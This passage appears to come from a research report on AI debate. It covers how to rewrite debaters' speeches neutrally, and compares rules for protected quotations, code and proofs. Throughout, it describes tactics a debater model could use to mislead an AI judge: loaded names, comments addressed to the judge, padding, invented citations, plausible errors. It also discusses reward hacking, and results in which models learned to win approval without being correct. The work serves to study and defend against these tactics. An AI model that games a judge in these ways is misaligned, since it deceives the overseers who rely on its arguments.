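Both versions have the same tree, a call to `sort` on `rows` with `slow_legacy_key` as the key. The similar-looking `sorted(rows, key=slow_legacy_key)` has a different tree and would fail the check.

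The comparison is stricter than necessary, because programs with different trees can behave identically. For numbers, `n + 1` and `1 + n` give the same result. But no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, and a false alarm does little harm when the rewriting software can use the debater's original instead. A fragment that doesn't parse, such as half of a statement, can also go to the judge as typed, except for its comments.

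A formatter also keeps a debater from gaining an advantage through layout, for instance by squeezing its own code into a few tidy lines and spreading the opponent's over a page. It won't remove unused functions added as padding, but other tools can find most of these, and the judge's copy could replace them with a note such as "two unused functions omitted".

Code comments should be left out by default, partly because they can contain text addressed to the judge. If a comment contains information the judge needs, such as the unit of a variable, the debater can put it in the prose, where the neutral rewriter will restate it plainly. The debater can also quote a comment as evidence. For example, if the company's programmers wrote "too slow, replace this" beside the old index, the debater can quote those words, and the program can check them against the company's code like any other quotation.

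Docstrings need one extra precaution. Syntax trees usually include them, so the program has to remove them from both trees before comparing.

### A function name that argues

In the invented speech, the debater says that the line `rows.sort(key=slow_legacy_key)` "shows why" the old index is slow. The line sorts the rows by a value that a function computes for each one. It doesn't show how that function works or how long it takes, so the only support for the claim is the word "slow" in the function's name.

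Reformatting the line won't remove the name, because the line is already in standard form, and there are no comments to remove. The name is also part of the syntax tree, so any check that requires an identical tree will preserve it. The program needs a separate rule for whether the judge should see the name.

Python defines two of the four names in the line, `sort` and `key`, and changing either would cause an error. A programmer chose the other two, `rows` and `slow_legacy_key`, but renaming them in the running copy would be safe only if the program could change every occurrence.

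The judge's copy avoids this problem because nobody runs it. It could show:

```python
rows.sort(key=function_1)
```

A note would explain that `function_1` is a function whose definition the debater hasn't shown. The judge could then see that the line proves very little. A debater with better evidence, such as the function's code or a measurement of its speed, could present that instead.

The new name also removes some real information. "Legacy" suggests that the function belongs to the old index, which may matter to the argument. The program could ask a language model for a name that keeps "legacy" and drops "slow", but models are unreliable at this. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three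 models on about 176,000 pieces of Java-style code and found that they recovered suitable names best when they could see the surrounding class and the functions directly connected to it. A debater who shows only one line doesn't provide that context. It is simpler to use a numbered name and let the debater say in prose that the function belongs to the old index.

If the debater made up the name for the debate, a numbered name is a fair replacement. If the name comes from the company's code, the debater can still quote it in the prose as weak evidence: "The company's programmers named this function slow_legacy_key." The opponent can reply that the name may be out of date.

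The names in both debaters' code should be replaced with short numbered names of the same form, because differences in name length can shift a judge's verdict. The renaming program must also avoid any name the code already uses, just as i can't be renamed k in a sum that already contains k.

### When names are part of the meaning

Removing every name would be excessive, because models use names to work out what a program does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models summarise programs before and after replacing the names. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper with the original names. Without them, it described the code line by line and never identified the game. Across a set of programs built from classes (groups of related functions and data), GPT-4o's summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. DeepSeek V3's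 score fell less, from 87.7 to 76.7.

For solutions to programming contests, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Contest programmers tend to use names like `a` and `n`, which carry little information. The results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, because choosing between two descriptions is easier than writing one. A debate judge can choose between the debaters' descriptions, but may still need names to follow a long program. It seems sensible to replace only names that express a disputed claim, such as "slow", "safe" or "correct", and to keep names like `total_price`.

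Names can also form an interface that other code depends on. Ignoring this caused problems in SwallowCode, a collection of Python programs restyled for training language models. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) discarded code that wouldn't compile or that an automatic style checker scored below 7 out of 10. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the rest to follow Google's style guide for Python.

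A model trained on the restyled code scored 7 to 9 points higher on two programming benchmarks than one trained on the same code before restyling. A further rewrite, which made each program complete and more efficient, added 5 to 6 points. But on another benchmark, MBPP, the restyled code lowered the score by about 10 points. MBPP's tests call functions by names that often break the usual conventions. Restyling had standardised the names, so the tests called functions that didn't exist. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP from their evaluation because the mismatch hid how well the models could program.

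These gains measure how much a model learns from uniform code, not whether each program still does what it did before. The style rewrite also added error handling, which can change what a program does when something goes wrong. That may improve training data, but in a debate it would credit the debater with code it didn't write. Fujii and colleagues also found in early trials that asking the model to fix the style and improve the program in one step often produced worse code. A formatter suits debate better because it changes only the layout.

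### Running the code and checking the proof

The program can often give the judge the result of running the code, which is more useful than a tidier version of it. Names and comments can sway a model that predicts the code's output, but they don't change the result of running it. When Le and colleagues put misleading names in complex programs, the share of outputs that Qwen3-Coder predicted correctly fell from 92.6% to 83.7%.

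Asking the judge to imagine tests is a poor substitute for running them. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and use them to assess each program. This reduced the average effect of misleading comments, names and unused code from 8.4 points to 4.1 on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The judge's accuracy on unaltered programs also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running the tests would remove the judge's errors in working out what the code does.

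A report of a program run should state what the computer did, on which input and how many times. For the line in the speech, a made-up example might be "sorted 50,000 rows in random order in 0.31 s, median of five runs". The word "verified" alone would be too vague, as it is for quotations.

Messages that a debater's program prints shouldn't reach the judge as part of the result. For example, the output "The old index is hopeless: 2.10 s" contains both a measurement and an opinion. The checking program can measure the time itself and report only the number.

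Each side should also be able to choose an input. Python sorts a list faster when the list is already nearly in order, so a defender of the old index would test on sorted rows and an opponent on shuffled ones. Running both tests shows the judge how much the result depends on the data. Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, since it may fail on an input nobody tried.

The larger uncertainty is whether the test addresses the claim in dispute, which is that the company should replace its old index. A slow run shows that sorting these rows takes a long time on one computer. The debater's conclusion also requires that the company's everyday queries run this line, that the new index would avoid the delay, and that the time saved justifies switching. The run provides no evidence for any of these. The opponent could accept the measurement and still win by showing that the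 company sorts its rows only once a month.

Proofs have the same limitation. Suppose a proof checker confirms that the cost of the old index satisfies this inequality:

T(n) ≤ c n log n

The inequality only sets an upper limit on the cost, but the debater makes the stronger claim that the cost "grows as" c n log n. If the cost were just c n, the inequality would still hold for every n from 3 upwards (using natural logarithms), and the index would be faster than the debater suggests. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the index is slow. It may also concern an idealised index that differs from the one the company uses.

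Judges may find it hard to spot when a program tests something other than what the debater claims. The title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that even programmers have this difficulty with assertions, the lines in a software test that state what the result should be. The checking program should therefore show the tested statement in plain words next to the debater's claim, and give the opponent a turn to point out any difference.

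## Comparing rules for protected passages

Anyone who adds a neutral rewriter to a debate needs a rule for protected passages that applies to both sides. No published experiment appears to have exempted passages from neutral rewriting, so a comparison of rules has to rely on related experiments and reasoning about incentives.

### Seven rules for one speech

The table compares seven rules that a debate could use. Some of them can be combined.

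| Rule | Error it prevents | Persuasion it leaves | Honest argument it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword everything | Debaters' loaded wording surviving in quotations, names or comments | The choice of claims | Any argument that needs exact evidence |
| Copy every protected passage | The rewriter changing a figure, formula or quotation | Invented quotations, loaded names, impressive citations | A restrained speech facing one full of protected text |
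| Copy only what a program has verified | Invented quotations and references reaching the judge as evidence | Accurate but selective evidence | The debater's own measurements and derivations |
| Convert to a standard form where a program can check equivalence | An advantage from units, layout or function names | Emotive quotations, selective figures | An argument that depends on the form, such as a factorised equation |
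| Cap the protected passages | A speech that consists mostly of text the rewriter can't change | The most persuasive passages that fit | A long proof |
| Move the passages to an exhibit list with neutral labels | Evidence gaining weight from repetition or a famous name | The wording of the exhibits | Reasoning that alternates between words and equations |
| Allow only quotations | False or loaded statements in the debater's own words | Selective quotation | Inferences, and claims that a source omits something |

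Under the first rule, the invented speech about the database index might become:

> In the benchmark, the new index took less than half as long as the old one, which is evidence against the opposing answer. The manual describes the old index as slow on unordered data. A recent proof shows that the work required rises steeply with size, and a line of sorting code shows why.

This version reads smoothly, but it gives the judge and the opponent no exact figure, quotation or formula to check. It still contains the word "slow" because that word is part of the debater's claim about the manual.

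Copying every protected passage produces the neutral version shown at the start of the report. A debater could exploit this rule by adding citations that contribute nothing to the argument. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests AI judges for bias by having a model insert a plausible academic citation into an answer. The paper treats the citation as a surface cue that shouldn't affect the score, but copying every citation would keep that cue in the version the judge reads.

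Copying only verified passages works well for the quoted sentence, which a program can find in the manual, and for the 60%, which it can calculate from the two times. But if the debater ran the benchmark itself, the times have no outside source, and a strict version of the rule would remove the best evidence in the speech. Copying the times with a label such as "the debater's own measurement, not checked" would be better, since the opponent can at least challenge an exact figure.

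A standard form changes little in this speech. The two times already share a unit, the formula stays as the debater typed it, and `slow_legacy_key` becomes `function_1`. The conversion should happen after the debater has finished writing. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without a critic, they tried requiring it to write solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly. They suspect the format diverted the model from the mathematics.

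An exhibit list separates the argument from its evidence. The speech would refer to "exhibit 1" and so on, and the judge would see this list beside it:

1. Benchmark, new index: 0.84 s
2. Benchmark, old index: 2.10 s
3. Calculated from exhibits 1 and 2: a reduction of 60%
4. Manual, sentence 212: "Some users report that the old index is slow on unsorted input, which we could not reproduce."
5. Source A, a proof: T(n) = c n log n
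6. Code supplied by the debater: `rows.sort(key=function_1)`

The list makes it easier to see that exhibit 4 is weak and that exhibit 6 proves almost nothing. But the judge has to look back and forth from the speech to the list, which would make a page of algebra with explanations between steps hard to follow. The rewriter could also cite the wrong exhibit, so the speech would still need a check for misplaced evidence.

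If debaters could only quote, the speech would be reduced to the manual's sentence and quotations from the benchmark report and Rao's paper. The judge in the story debates was most accurate under this rule. In this debate, though, nobody could point out that 0.84 s is 60% less than 2.10 s unless that comparison already appeared in a source.

### The displacement argument

Suppose a debater writes 16 candidate speeches and submits the one that a model finds most convincing. If the candidates differ only in their prose, a perfect rewriter turns all of them into the same text. Writing R(s) for the rewritten version of a speech s, and J for how convincing the judge finds it:

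J(R(s₁)) = J(R(s₂)) = … = J(R(s₁₆))

If candidate speeches become identical after rewriting, choosing among them gains nothing. But if one quotes the manual and another quotes a customer's complaint, they remain different, and choosing the more convincing one still helps. The same is true of training, because a difference between two speeches can affect the reward only if it reaches the judge. A neutral rewriter therefore shifts the search for persuasive material to whatever it leaves unchanged.

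Rewriting can even intensify the search for persuasive evidence. Suppose a speech's persuasiveness is the sum of a prose part and an evidence part, which vary independently across the candidates, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Without rewriting, the sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning speech averages 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50 above the mean, with half of that from each part.

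| | Gain from prose | Gain from evidence | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| With perfect rewriting | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Rewriting reduces the total gain by 29% but raises the gain from evidence by 41%, because the debater no longer has to compromise between the best prose and the best evidence. The gain from evidence measures how persuasive the evidence is, and persuasive evidence may not be sound.

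The argument assumes that the rewriter gives the same output for every wording of the same content. Real rewriters don't, and choosing among 16 candidates would also select for the rewriter's errors. If 5% of rewrites made a claim sound stronger than the original, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%. During training, the program could rewrite each speech several times and average the judge's scores to reduce the effect of one lucky rewrite. Averaging wouldn't correct for wordings that the rewriter reliably makes stronger, so the program should still look for those.

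The argument also assumes that prose carries only style. But prose also carries claims, so some of the pressure to persuade will shift to the choice of claims rather than to protected passages. And if a question has only one relevant figure, debaters have little evidence to choose from.

### Tests of displacement

The most direct evidence comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), in which a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. The judge saw only the problem and the code, so the programs differed only in material that a neutral rewriter would protect. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47%, and 27% passed the tests. Choosing the judge's preferred program from the 16 raised the acceptance rate to about 88%, but the pass rate only to 29%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase in acceptance came from names and comments,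 which a standard form could remove, and how much came from plausible mistakes in the code itself.

A plain format evidently doesn't stop a model from learning to mislead. Zhou also trained models on school mathematics, using a format with only an answer and a record of the reasoning. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct. The wrong answers it accepted became shorter on average, and their errors were in the arithmetic, not the presentation.

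These experiments had no opposing debater, and the models were small. In one remedy, the judge wrote down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, which reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. However, this requires a judge that can solve the problem, and in the debates that matter most, the judge often can't do so alone. On the coding problems, the remedy made the weakest judge slightly worse.

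Blocking one kind of persuasion doesn't always cause an equal increase in another. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write replies as a counsellor, using rewards from a second model that predicted psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a third model looked for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage, such as opening most replies with "Okay", and wrote penalties for them. It found 20 such habits in one training run, some in wording and others in content.

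By the end, replies showed fewer than two of these habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. Quality on a separate benchmark was also higher with penalties, at 3.84 against 3.39. This is evidence against complete displacement, although the count can't include habits that nobody found. The most common habits never disappeared, and retraining the reward model to recognise them didn't prevent the problem either.

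### When pressure on evidence favours the truth

Displacement may be desirable, because a rewriter that makes debaters compete on evidence should help the judge if the side with the correct answer usually has better evidence. Khan and colleagues found support for this when they rated 20 debaters separately on correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and the difference was larger for stronger debaters. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, later work with a trained judge also supported it, since debate was the only method compared in which the judge's accuracy rose significantly as the debater became stronger.

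Selecting solutions for a judge's approval seems to reduce accuracy mainly when there is no opponent. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment tested this on coding problems from LiveCodeBench, the collection that Zhou used. When it selected for the judge's approval alone, the solutions won more often but became less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. The main coding result covers only ten problems, and letting the solver reply lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

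The reply that evidence favours the truth is most convincing when a program checks the evidence, as in the story debates. If debaters can submit invented quotations as protected text, the honest side loses part of its advantage. Debaters may also win by presenting more evidence rather than better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far it changed people's attitudes, for both human and AI persuaders. Limiting how much the AI could say reduced its persuasiveness to the human level. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 200 or 300 words instead of 100, the longer arguments were more persuasive to a model judge.

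### How a cap can hurt a long proof

A cap limits how much a debater can gain from the quantity of protected text, but a debater can meet a percentage cap by padding the speech. The invented speech has 112 protected characters, a share of 38%. If the cap were 30%, the debater could meet it by adding 81 characters of filler without removing any evidence. With a fixed limit of 100 protected characters, the debater would have to cut something, though it could be the formula rather than the more persuasive quotation.

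A fixed limit can still favour one side, because some true claims take much more space to prove than to deny. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a program sorts every list correctly. The debater who says it doesn't needs only one list on which it fails, such as `[2, 1, 1]`, which takes nine characters. The other needs an argument that covers every list, with perhaps 900 characters of formulas and code. Under a limit of 250 characters, the judge would see little more than a quarter of that proof, and the opponent could truthfully say that most of the steps were missing.

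The cap therefore handicaps the debater with the correct answer if the program works, but not if it fails, because the correct debater then needs only nine characters. This difference might not show up in average accuracy, so anyone testing a cap should report results separately for questions on which the correct side needs a long proof.

A proof checker could solve part of the problem. The debater would submit the full proof, and the judge would see a one-line result that didn't count towards the limit. For arguments that a program can't check, the opponent could name the step it disputes, and the debater could show that step in full. This would spread the proof over several rounds, but it wouldn't help much if the flaw was in how the steps fit together.

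### What to monitor during training

Displacement should be measurable before it does much harm. The simplest measure is the protected share, which the program should record for each debater at regular training steps. The program should calculate it from the debater's original text, because rewriting changes the length of the prose. The neutral version of the invented speech has the same 112 protected characters but 320 in total, which lowers the share to 35%. Separate figures for quotations, code and numbers would show where any growth occurs.

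The program should also record how many passages fail verification on the first attempt. A rise suggests that debaters are inventing evidence or testing the limits of the check. A fall is harder to interpret, because debaters may have become more accurate or learned to make false claims in a form the program doesn't check.

Neither number shows whether the protected passages help the judge. To find out, the program can take debates with known answers and present each one twice, once in full and once with every protected passage replaced by a note such as "figure omitted":

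benefit = accuracy with the passages − accuracy without them

Elasky and colleagues used a similar method to measure what later rounds add to a debate. When the judge saw only the opening statements, it gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions, depending on the models. If removing protected passages changes as few verdicts, their benefit will be hard to measure without many debates. Removing a figure can also make a sentence incomprehensible, so the method may overstate how much the figure itself helps.

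| Protected share | Benefit to the judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Debaters are finding better evidence |
| Rising | Falling | Persuasive material is moving into protected passages |
| Steady | Falling | Debaters are choosing more selective or loaded passages |

The known answers should come from questions set aside for monitoring, and the debaters shouldn't be rewarded based on them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted the claims in each conversation and estimated how many were accurate. Doing both for debates would help distinguish a speech with more good evidence from one that simply has more claims.

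Fixed measures can miss new tactics, which the method of Baldo and colleagues could also help detect. Every few training steps, a model could compare the protected passages in winning and losing speeches and describe any habit that had become more common in the winning ones. A person could then decide whether the habit was a good use of evidence or a trick that needed a new rule.

### An experiment to compare the rules

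None of the three closest existing experiments set exact passages aside or let a debater adapt to the rewriting, both of which are essential here. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) had a model restyle human-written dialogue to resemble machine-written dialogue. Human readers misjudged 14.2% of the pairs before the restyling and substantially fewer afterwards. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reworded every response in its test and found that reward models' preferences mostly stayed the same. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to separate legal content from rhetoric in arguments to AI judges, but found only small differences, none statistically significant.

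*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to the size of the effect. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The team kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller. A neutral rewriter could remove jargon and some of the extra length, but it would have to keep any fallacies to stay faithful to the argument.

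Liu and colleagues gave each tactic sometimes to the side with the correct answer and sometimes to the other side. A test of the seven rules should do the same with optimised debaters:

1. Choose 1,200 questions with reliable answers, divided among texts, code and mathematics.
2. Tell the debaters which rule applies, so that they can adapt to it.
3. Have the optimised debater write 16 candidate speeches for each answer, and process all of them under the rule.
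4. Let one judge model select the most convincing processed speech.
5. Set that speech against an opponent that wrote only one, and have a different judge give the verdict.
6. Repeat the test without selection, and run both versions under a control condition with no rewriting.

The questions need to be chosen carefully. *When does debate help a weak judge?* dropped the coding datasets BigCodeBench and APPS because too many of their labels were wrong. On others, including HumanEval+, its models already scored about as high as the labels allowed.

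The main results would be two win rates, one for debaters defending the correct answer (C) and one for debaters defending the incorrect answer (I), each measured with 1 and with 16 candidates:

truth advantage gained = (C₁₆ − C₁) − (I₁₆ − I₁)

Suppose that under one rule, selection raises the correct debater's win rate from 75% to 85% and the incorrect debater's from 25% to 30%. The correct debater gains 5 points more than the incorrect one, so pressure on the debaters favours the truth. If the rates rose to 80% and 40% under another rule, the difference would be −10 points, even though debaters on both sides had become more persuasive. The experiment should also let both sides select from 16 candidates, because that is closer to training. In those debates, the correct debater's win rate equals the judge's accuracy.

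Small improvements take many debates to detect. For a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy, the usual formula gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

This number of debates for each rule gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Planning for about 1,200 leaves room for speeches that the rewriter fails to process. Using the same questions under every rule makes the comparison more sensitive. If two rules led to different verdicts on 15% of the questions, about 470 questions would be enough. *Judging the Judges* similarly estimates that 400 paired cases can reveal differences of 4 to 5 points. But seven rules allow 21 comparisons, and at the 5% level about one of them would look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance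 and keep the larger sample of about 1,200.

With one-round debates, testing seven rules and the control would require about 307,000 candidate speeches. At the price Arcadia Alignment paid, about $500 for 52,500 model calls, the speeches would cost roughly $3,000, and rewriting them might cost as much again. Human judges would cost more. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 to judge one debate, so at that rate 1,200 people would cost $5,400 for each rule. People should still judge debates under the most promising rules, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges.

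Selecting the best of 16 speeches is only a substitute for training. As Arcadia Alignment points out, it can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and then uses on all the others. The two or three best rules would therefore need full training runs, with the protected share and the benefit to the judge recorded throughout.
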